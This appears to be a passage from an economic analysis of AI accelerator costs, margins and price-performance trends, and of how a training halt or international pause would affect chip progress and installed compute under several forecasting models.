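A chip that costs $6,000 to make and sells at a 60 percent margin has a price of $15,000 (6,000 / 0.4). Suppose the next generation is twice as fast and costs $8,000 to make, and demand is strong enough for the seller to charge $30,000.

| | Old chip | New chip in a shortage | New chip after the shortage |
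|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (units) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Production cost | $6,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Production cost per unit of speed | $6 | $4 | $4 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| Price | $15,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Price per unit of speed | $15 | $15 | $10 |

The cost of each unit of speed falls by a third, but buyers still pay $15 for it because the margin has risen from 60 to 73 percent. When the shortage ends and the margin returns to 60 percent, the price falls by a third without any new engineering.

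The same relationship in terms of performance is

performance per dollar of price = performance per dollar of cost × (1 − m)

A small increase in margin raises a chip's price more when the margin is already high. If production cost stays the same, an increase from 80 to 81 percent raises the price by 5 percent, while an increase from 40 to 41 percent raises it by less than 2 percent.

### What an AI accelerator costs to make

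The table shows how Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's B200 costs $6,400 to make. The last component is the total minus the others.

| Component | Cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $900 | $17,000 per silicon wafer, with about 60 percent of dies working |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 192 gigabytes at about $15 each |
| Packaging | $1,100 | Nvidia's estimated share of TSMC's packaging revenue, divided by chips shipped |
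| Failed packages | $1,000 | 65 to 95 percent of packages pass their tests |
| Power parts, circuit board and assembly | $500 | Remainder |

Failed packages are expensive because nobody can recover the dies and memory inside them. Their cost is also the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700.

At a price of $35,000, the B200's gross margin would be 82 percent. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the margin on the earlier H100 above 85 percent. Nvidia reported a lower margin for the company as a whole, 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Most of its revenue from recent chips comes from boards and servers that also contain other parts, and it probably earns less on those parts. The company-wide figure is therefore the better guide to the profit on what data centre owners buy.

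Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent and logic stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Memory's share in late 2025 could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent if the errors in the cost estimates all pushed it the same way. Newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

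The four designers' components cost about $52 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Components therefore made up roughly 27 percent of what buyers paid, which implies an average margin of about 73 percent. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, because the sales data include some Chinese designers and the component costs, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, include unfinished or unsold chips. But the implied margin is close to the one Nvidia reports, which suggests the cost estimates are about right.

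### The dispute over long-run chip prices

Economists have argued for years about whether ordinary processors stopped getting cheaper in the 2000s. Their prices nearly stopped falling, according to the official US producer price index. Thompson and Spanuth, using an official index, found that performance per dollar grew by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013.

In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) argued that the official index had missed most of the decline in prices. The index tracks the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it introduced better ones, but in the mid-2000s Intel began to leave old chips' list prices almost unchanged.

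Suppose Intel sells a chip with a speed of 100 for $300, then introduces one with a speed of 140 for the same price. If it cuts the old chip's price to $214 to match the new chip's price per unit of speed, the index falls by 29 percent. If it leaves the old chip at $300, the index doesn't change, although anyone who buys the new chip gets 40 percent more speed for the same money.

Byrne and his colleagues used the prices of chips when they were new to estimate how price varied with measured performance. The resulting price index, called a hedonic index, fell by more than 40 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10 percent a year.

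Kenneth Flamm was less optimistic in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018). He estimated that smaller transistors had lowered the cost of manufacturing a transistor by 20 to 30 percent a year on average while the old pattern lasted. He concluded from evidence on prices, manufacturing costs and chip quality that improvement had slowed.

Changes in margins can't explain much of this disagreement. A fall of more than 40 percent a year compounds to almost 90 percent in four years. Intel's gross margin was around 60 percent at the time, so giving up all of it would have lowered prices by only about 60 percent. If the hedonic index is right, the cost of a given amount of performance must have fallen a great deal.

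Measuring performance is the harder problem. A processor with twice as many cores can score nearly twice as high on a test that runs many jobs at once, yet run a single program no faster. Processor performance can also keep improving when transistors are no longer getting much cheaper, because designers may find better uses for them. Flamm may therefore be right about manufacturing, and Byrne and his colleagues may be right about what buyers got. AI developers gain more than most buyers from chips that do many calculations in parallel, so the more optimistic measure is probably more accurate for them.

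### What the accelerator trend measures

Epoch AI's trend for AI chips avoids the problem with the official index because it compares different chips by their performance. Epoch AI estimates the trend at 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, and its *Trends in AI* still showed the same figure in November 2026.

Performance here means the peak number of operations per second on the chip's specification sheet, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't count as higher performance. Real workloads often run well below the peak, especially when memory can't supply data fast enough. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the accelerator alone, without the server, networking or building.

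The measure only partly captures changes in margin, because Epoch AI uses a single price for most chips and so misses any discounts or surcharges after launch. The exception is the H100, whose price it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The trend therefore mainly shows how each new generation's launch price compares with its speed.

Among the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips. The data therefore don't support the idea that the average improved because buyers moved to Google's and Amazon's chips, which Epoch AI prices without an Nvidia-sized margin.

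A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, a gain of 49 percent a year over nine years. If Nvidia's margin on these chips rose over that time, production cost per unit of performance fell even faster than price, and the price trend understates technical progress. With a margin of 60 percent on the P100 and 80 percent on the GB300, for example, performance per dollar of production cost would have risen 74-fold, or 61 percent a year.

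### Memory, rents and shortages in 2026

The trend ends in 2025, before a sharp rise in memory prices. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (August 2026) reported that many servers with Nvidia chips would cost over 15 percent more from early 2027 because of memory prices. Apple and Qualcomm had also raised prices because of chip shortages.

Nvidia is absorbing part of the increase. 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*, a Chinese technology news report, says the company told investors in August that memory costs would reduce its margin to 71 or 72 percent by the quarter ending in January 2027. Nvidia expected 72 to 73 percent in the following financial year, helped by higher prices and new products. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also reported that rising costs had led Nvidia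 to revise its pricing for that year. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that the forecast for the January quarter was unchanged in November.

If a server's price rises by 15 percent while its margin falls from 75 to 72.5 percent, its production cost must have risen by about a quarter. The buyer gets 13 percent less performance per dollar from the same machine, even though no technical knowledge has been lost. The B200 is just as exposed to higher component costs. If its memory doubled in price, the chip would cost about $10,100 to make instead of $6,400, including the memory lost in failed packages.

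Rents show the effect of scarcity even more clearly, because the hardware doesn't change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of a one-year rental contract for the H100, which came out in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though the arrival of better chips would normally lower its value. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the rent on the trading platform Ornn was $3.28, 22 percent more than a month earlier. Companies that couldn't get enough of the latest chips had apparently turned to old ones.

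These rents come from different sources and types of contract, so they don't form one series. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rent was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Still, an owner who rented out an H100 all year at $2.74 an hour would take in about $24,000, nearly the chip's 2025 purchase price, before paying for electricity and other data-centre costs.

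According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. High-bandwidth memory then became the bottleneck and will probably remain so through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for its EUV machines. Leading-edge logic was easier to get because AI chip designers could outbid phone and laptop makers, but it may become scarcer as new AI chips move to 3-nanometre processes.

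### How quickly prices would fall if demand did

A large fall in AI demand would shorten the queue of buyers and leave suppliers with stock they had expected to sell. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. At the October quarter's rate, $390 billion would cover Nvidia's production costs for more than three years. Nvidia could try to postpone or renegotiate some purchases, but it couldn't protect its prices simply by making fewer chips.

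Surplus chips in data centres would also compete with new ones. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than two years old account for about 84 percent of the computing power sold so far, so the surplus would be nearly as good as new.

Nvidia lost the market for the H20, a chip designed for China, when the American government restricted its export in 2025. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it no longer expected to use. The accounts that NVIDIA (2026) published a year later imply a gross margin of 60.5 percent in the quarter of the charge, about ten points lower than it would otherwise have been. Lost demand can thus reduce a reported margin within three months. Other buyers got no discount, so a lower reported margin in a slump does not always mean cheaper chips.

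The table gives rough judgements of how fast each effect of a large, lasting fall in demand would appear.

| Effect | Begins after | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rents fall | Days or weeks | Until the surplus is in use |
| Memory gets cheaper | About two quarters, once the shortage ends | Until demand recovers or memory makers cut output |
| Nvidia accepts lower margins | Two to four quarters | Until buyers compete for chips again |
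| Less manufacturing practice keeps costs up | Within the first year | Mostly one generation of chips |
| Research cuts slow the fall in cost | Two or three years | Until the lost research is made up |

The last effect is slow because the next chips are already far along in development. Nvidia has scheduled Vera Rubin Ultra for 2027 and its successor, Feynman, for 2028. Firms would also be slow to cut research, as they were in past slumps.

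### How far prices could fall

Lower margins can improve price-performance only until the price reaches production cost. The next table starts from a margin of 75 percent, close to Nvidia's current one, and holds production cost constant. The last column shows how long the 49 percent trend would take to produce the same gain.

| Gross margin | Price compared with now | Performance per dollar | Equivalent time on trend |
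|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 1.0 times | None |
| 60% | 63% | 1.6 times | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 times | 1.7 years |
| 25% | 33% | 3.0 times | 2.8 years |
| 0% | 25% | 4.0 times | 3.5 years |

For the B200 chip alone, a price cut from $35,000 to $6,400 would improve performance per dollar 5.5-fold, equivalent to a little over four years of progress. Nvidia would be unlikely to cut the price that far, because it also has to pay for research and other overheads, which came to $9.2 billion in the October quarter. If it sold half as many chips and kept the same overheads, it could cut prices by about 59 percent before making an operating loss.

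Chip prices can fall below the current cost of production. Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' profits, which would also shrink in a slump. If the price of high-bandwidth memory fell by 60 percent, as the price of ordinary DRAM often has in a glut, a B200 would cost about $4,200 to make. A firm with unsold chips may also accept less than they cost to make, because it has already spent the money.

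Rents could fall further than purchase prices. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 13 cents an hour. An owner with idle chips might therefore rent them out for 50 cents an hour each rather than earn nothing. At such rents, developers with little money could use far more computing power, even if chip technology had stopped improving.

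Chips can get cheaper in the short term even if progress slows later. Suppose performance per dollar of production cost has been improving by 40 percent a year. Demand then falls, and within a year the gross margin drops from 75 to 60 percent and stays there. Performance per dollar of production cost keeps improving at the old rate for two years, then at 30 percent a year.

| Years after demand falls | Performance per dollar of cost, compared with the old trend | Performance per dollar of price, compared with the old trend |
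|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | 60% better |
| 3 | 7% worse | 49% better |
| 5 | 20% worse | 28% better |
| 10 | 45% worse | 12% worse |

Buyers would get more for their money than on the old trend for about eight years, although technical progress had slowed after two.

The gain from lower margins could disappear as soon as a halt ended. If developers rushed back to buy chips after five years and the margin returned to 75 percent, price-performance would fall from 28 percent above the old trend to 20 percent below it. Only those who had bought chips during the slump would still benefit from the low prices.

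## Hardware progress in AI forecasting models and a worked example of a halt

Forecasts of AI developers' computing power require an assumption about hardware progress. Some forecasters treat this progress as exogenous and extend a past trend in computation per dollar, while others make it depend on research spending. The choice matters little while spending keeps growing as before, but a training halt could interrupt that growth.

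### Forecasts in which chips improve on schedule

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Bio Anchors estimates when developers will be able to afford to train an AI that transforms the economy. It uses biological quantities, such as the amount of computation a brain does, to guess how much computation the training might take. The date also depends on computation per dollar, developers' spending and progress in algorithms. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra expected computation per dollar to double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. Cotra thought this was probably the least informed part of the forecast.

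Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time is growth of 32 percent a year, or a fourfold gain in five years. Epoch AI's measured rate of 49 percent a year would give a more than sevenfold gain over the same period. AI 2027's compute forecast is closer to Cotra's, with chips improving 35 percent a year, or 4.5-fold in five years. A halt would change these figures only if the forecaster changed the rate by hand.

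Forecasters sometimes assume that chips will keep improving at their past rate even when they study a slowdown in spending. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to AI progress if OpenAI's spending on compute grew more slowly, as the company projected. They measured progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and concluded that this length grows in proportion to compute. In their scenario, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The scenario assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

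That assumption matters more as spending slows. Suppose compute has been growing at 100 percent a year, with 60 points from higher spending and 40 from better chips. If spending stops growing, compute grows at 40 percent. If chip progress also halves, compute grows at only 20 percent, and AI progress is delayed much longer.

### Research spending in the Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes chips depend on research. Davidson fitted a semi-endogenous growth model to past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of computation per dollar:

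computation per dollar ∝ (cumulative research spending)^5

Because of the exponent, computation per dollar grows five times as fast as cumulative spending. Cumulative spending had recently been growing at about 5 percent a year, which implies 25 percent growth in computation per dollar, or a doubling every 2.8 years. If cumulative spending grew at 17 percent, computation per dollar would grow at 85 percent and double in about ten months. All growth rates in this section's models are continuously compounded.

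Davidson guessed that annual research spending would grow 17 percent a year once companies and governments "wake up" to what AI could do. He based this partly on American defence and space research after the Second World War. But cumulative spending would take years to reach the same growth rate. If annual spending has long grown at 5 percent, cumulative spending equals 20 years of spending at the current level (1 divided by 0.05), so a few larger budgets add little to it. The table starts from this 20-year total.

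| Years after annual spending starts growing at 17% | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 4 | 8% | 38% | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 11% | 53% | 1.3 years |
| 15 | 14% | 72% | 1.0 year |

A sudden budget cut has a faster effect. The growth rate of cumulative spending is this year's budget divided by all spending so far, so halving the budget immediately halves that rate, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Growth in computation per dollar then falls from 25 to 12.5 percent. In practice, buyers would see the effect later, and Davidson's full model includes a delay between research and new chips.

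The law of motion for chip density has the same form. With b = 0.2, density also grows with the fifth power of cumulative research (1/0.2 = 5). The agreement is encouraging because Davidson used data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, and Bloom and colleagues studied transistor density from 1971 to 2014. But neither estimate shows how much of the improvement the research caused.

The Full Takeoff Model also doesn't explain where research money comes from. Davidson assumed one growth rate for spending before the "wake-up" and another afterwards, and acknowledged that the model leaves out firms' incentives to invest. Anyone using it to study a halt would have to decide separately how far research budgets would fall.

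### How GATE responds to a cut in research

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, hardware efficiency H is the amount of computation per year that a dollar of hardware provides. It improves according to

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is annual spending on hardware research. The exponent φ, set at 0.0769, measures how much harder improvements get as chips get better. The exponent λ, set at 0.14, measures how strongly progress responds to this year's spending. Epoch AI assumed that spending starts at $100 billion a year and H grows at 27.5 percent, and chose the constant θ (0.192) to match.

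With λ at 0.14, halving research spending multiplies growth by 0.5^0.14, or 0.91, so progress slows only from 27.5 to 25 percent a year. In the law of motion, the corresponding exponent is 1, so halving research effort halves growth.

The low value of λ is weak evidence about chips because it is derived from chess software. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data on development effort, and multiplied it by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending. Users can choose any λ between 0.0625 and 1. Across that range, halving the budget slows progress by 4 to 50 percent.

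In the long run, chip progress depends more on research spending under GATE's default values than under Davidson's rule. To keep H growing at 27.5 percent a year, research spending has to grow at 15 percent a year in GATE (27.5 × 0.0769 / 0.14), compared with 5.5 percent under Davidson's rule. GATE also caps hardware efficiency at 100,000 times its starting level, and growth slows as H approaches the cap. After a thousandfold improvement, growth would be 40 percent of what it would be without the cap.

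The next table shows each model under the same cuts for five years. "Trend" means that research keeps growing fast enough to sustain the starting rate. After a cut, research stays flat at its lower level. The figures leave out GATE's ceiling, which would lower the model's trend figure from 4.0 to 3.7. They also use Davidson's simple rule instead of the full simulation.

| Model | What improves | Trend | Research halves after two years | Research halves at once |
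|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Computation per dollar | 4.0 times | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Full Takeoff Model | Computation per dollar | 3.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| GATE | Computation per dollar | 4.0 times | 3.6 times | 3.3 times |
| Law of motion | Transistor density | 5.8 times | 3.3 times | 2.2 times |

Three of the models have similar trends, but an immediate halving lowers the five-year result by about a sixth in GATE and almost half in the Full Takeoff Model, and doesn't lower it in Bio Anchors. Most of the difference between GATE and the Full Takeoff Model comes from λ, and Davidson's data aren't enough to determine its value.

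GATE comes closest to explaining research budgets, but it assumes an imaginary planner who chooses all investment for society's benefit. A planner who knew that training would resume in five years might keep funding chip research throughout a halt, even if Nvidia's shareholders might not. Unlike most overhang arguments, GATE accounts for how steeply the price of adding computing capacity rises with the speed of expansion. Developers who all rushed to buy chips after a halt would therefore get less for their money.

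### Growing compute during an agreed pause

Some models from 2026 describe what happens to an international agreement while chips keep accumulating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that stop capability research but keep adding chips, with installed compute doubling every six months throughout the pause.

The leading country starts six months ahead. If the other country secretly resumed research on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original lead because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as the gap closes. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up, needing 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two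 years.

That catch-up time is also the time the leader has to discover the programme and respond. Gan calculates how closely the countries must monitor each other to make cheating unattractive:

findings needed per month = 0.383 / months available to respond

The 0.383 measures how tempting a secret advance is compared with cooperation. At the start, inspectors need to be able to find a secret programme at a rate of 0.032 a month, or about once in 31 months. After two years, the required rate is 0.067. In Gan's example, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, because the monitoring would then cost more than the country gains from the agreement. The required rate reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. If compute doubles every three months, it reaches the limit after 10.9 months.

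The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and several other inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. One is that AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. According to Gan, the published forecasts of the group's current AI Futures Model have medians of 9 to 18 months for this period and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. This uncertainty hardly affects how long the agreement lasts. When Gan doubled the period to 36 months, the last workable date moved only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

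The shrinking response time and the expiry date depend on compute growth. If installed compute stayed constant, a secret programme would take as long in the third year as in the first, and the same monitoring would keep working. Some of Gan's other results hold even without compute growth. A halted leader still stays ahead for longer than its original lead, and monitoring still has to cost less than each country gains from cooperation.

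Gan acknowledges that a pause could change investment. Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, so if price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, buyers must increase their spending on chips about 2.7-fold every year. Spending on AI chips was $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of $240 billion. At that growth rate, it would reach about $4.6 trillion after three years and $33 trillion after five, almost a third of the world's current output. Six-month doubling might continue for the first year of a pause, but it is hard to believe it would continue through a long one, especially if AI companies can't offer customers better models.

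### Why growing compute can also make a pause safer

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) finds a benefit in the same assumption. Suppose a laboratory normally uses half of its compute to make models more capable. If it waits a year while its compute quadruples, it can do its planned research at the original speed with an eighth of its compute. The other three-eighths that it would normally use for this research can go to safety research or customers.

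The table varies how fast compute grows. Its middle column uses Gan's formula for an agreement between two equally capable countries, in which a secret advance would need 12 months at the start of the pause to become decisive. If research capacity grows at rate γ, half the growth rate of compute, the last month in which the agreement can hold is

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1) / (e^(6.9γ) − 1)]

| Compute doubles every | Last month an agreement between equals can hold | Compute needed to repeat the research after a year's wait |
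|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 3% |
| 6 months | 12 | 13% |
| 12 months | 22 | 25% |
| 24 months | 41 | 35% |
| Never | No limit | 50% |

Fast hardware progress gives a cautious laboratory more spare compute for safety, but it also helps a country that cheats on the agreement. With a two-year doubling time, the agreement would outlast the 36-month pause in Gan's example, but the laboratory would gain much less from waiting.

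In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, growing compute can reduce risk even when safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent, because the laboratory resumes with more compute, gets through the later stages faster and spends less time operating dangerous models. This result assumes that each gain in capability is equally risky however quickly it comes. If rapid gains are disproportionately dangerous, catching up could add risk, which is the worry behind the hardware overhang argument.

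### A five-year halt with the law of motion

A worked example shows how much a halt might slow chips if compute growth is not fixed in advance. It uses the law of motion derived from Moore's law, with density growing at 35 percent a year and b = 0.2. Let E be all the research done during the halt, measured in years of work at the starting level of effort. Density then rises by a factor of

(1 + 0.07 × E)^5

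On trend, research effort grows by 7 percent a year, so in five years firms do about six years' worth of work at the starting level. If effort halves at once and stays there, they do only 2.5 years' worth. If it halves after two years, they do 2.1 years' worth before the cut and 1.7 after it.

| Case | Research done in five years (E) | Density after five years | Time behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|
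| Trend | 6.0 | 5.8 times | None |
| Effort halves after two years | 3.9 | 3.3 times | 1.6 years |
| Effort halves at once | 2.5 | 2.2 times | 2.7 years |

A two-year delay is more realistic than an immediate effect. Chip firms kept most of their research going in past slumps, and projects near completion would still reach factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements usually have to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

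Halving research effort is an extreme assumption. AI accounts for roughly a third of chip sales. If it funds a similar share of research, losing all of that funding, with no replacement, would reduce research effort by only about a third. The next table varies AI's share of research funding and the delay. In every case, the halt removes all AI-funded research and other research stays flat.

| AI's share of research funding | No delay | Two-year delay | Three-year delay |
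|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 times | 5.2 times | 5.5 times |
| 10% | 3.9 times | 4.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One third | 2.9 times | 3.9 times | 4.5 times |
| Half | 2.2 times | 3.3 times | 4.0 times |

The top row falls short of the 5.8-fold trend because research stays flat instead of growing. If phone makers and other customers kept the remaining research growing at 7 percent a year, the result for a share of one third and a two-year delay would rise from 3.9 to 4.2.

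A halt to frontier training alone would probably remove only part of AI's chip spending. If it removed half, total chip sales would fall by a sixth. Based on past slumps, research spending would then fall by 7 percent (a response of 0.4), or by 18 percent if it responded as strongly as in 2009 (a response of 1.1). With a two-year delay and flat effort afterwards, density would rise 4.9-fold after the smaller cut and 4.4-fold after the larger one, leaving chips five to nine months behind trend after five years. Most of the shortfall after the smaller cut comes from the assumption that research stops growing.

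These results imply that an overhang would be somewhat smaller but would still exist. To keep density below twice its starting level for five years, the halt would have to cut research effort by about 58 percent immediately. After a two-year delay, no cut would be enough, because density would already have doubled.

### From density to computation per dollar

Developers buy computation rather than transistors, and price-performance has grown faster than density. The next table therefore also applies the law of motion to price-performance, with a growth rate of 40 percent (Epoch AI's 49 percent converted to continuous compounding) and b = 0.175.

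The last column adds the 1.6-fold gain that buyers would get if sellers' gross margin fell from 75 to 60 percent. All the cuts except the last take effect after two years.

| Research effort | Density | Computation per dollar, same margin | Computation per dollar, lower margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on trend | 5.8 times | 7.4 times | 11.8 times |
| Falls 7% | 4.9 times | 6.2 times | 9.9 times |
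| Falls by a third | 3.9 times | 4.7 times | 7.5 times |
| Falls by half | 3.3 times | 3.9 times | 6.3 times |
| Falls by half at once | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |

If AI-funded research disappeared and effort fell by a third, the lower margin would roughly offset the lost progress. Buyers would get 7.5 times as much computation per dollar as at the start, compared with 7.4 times on the old trend. If the margin returned to 75 percent after the halt, they would get only 4.7 times as much.

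The estimate of b has little effect on the result over five years. If research effort had to grow by 15 percent a year to sustain the trend, as in GATE, b would be 0.375, and halving effort after two years would give a 3.8-fold improvement instead of 3.9. The result depends much more on the assumption that progress falls in proportion to research effort. With GATE's λ of 0.14, even an immediate halving of effort would leave most of the progress intact.

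The example uses a single figure for research effort, but research on high-bandwidth memory and accelerators depends more on AI money than transistor research does. Computation per dollar could therefore fall further behind than transistor density. For training, it could fall even further behind if engineers turned to chips that run existing models.

Slower progress can also make chips cheaper to own. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises Cotra's argument that chipmakers could spread the research cost of each design over a longer production run, and competition would then lower prices. Buyers could also keep their chips longer before better ones made them obsolete. A $30,000 chip costs $7,500 a year if its owner keeps it for four years, but $5,000 a year if they keep it for six. The table's figures for computation per dollar don't include this saving.

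### What buyers add to installed compute

A lower price per unit of computation does not create an overhang unless someone buys the chips. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so that year's purchases made up two-thirds of the total. Suppose a halt then begins, chip spending drops to half its 2025 level and stays there for five years, and margins don't change. If nothing wears out, installed compute would grow as follows.

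| Chip spending during the halt | Chip progress | Installed compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 2025 level | Research effort halves after two years | 5.5 times |
| Half the 2025 level | Stays on trend | 7.5 times |
| Same as 2025 | Research effort halves after two years | 10 times |
| Same as 2025 | Stays on trend | 14 times |

At the 2.25-fold yearly growth that AI 2027 projected, installed compute would rise 58-fold in the same five years. Keeping chip spending flat would therefore leave installed compute at about a quarter of that level, even if chip technology advanced as fast as before. Also halving research effort would reduce it by about another 30 percent. In this example, the overhang depends more on how many chips companies buy during a halt than on the halt's effect on research.
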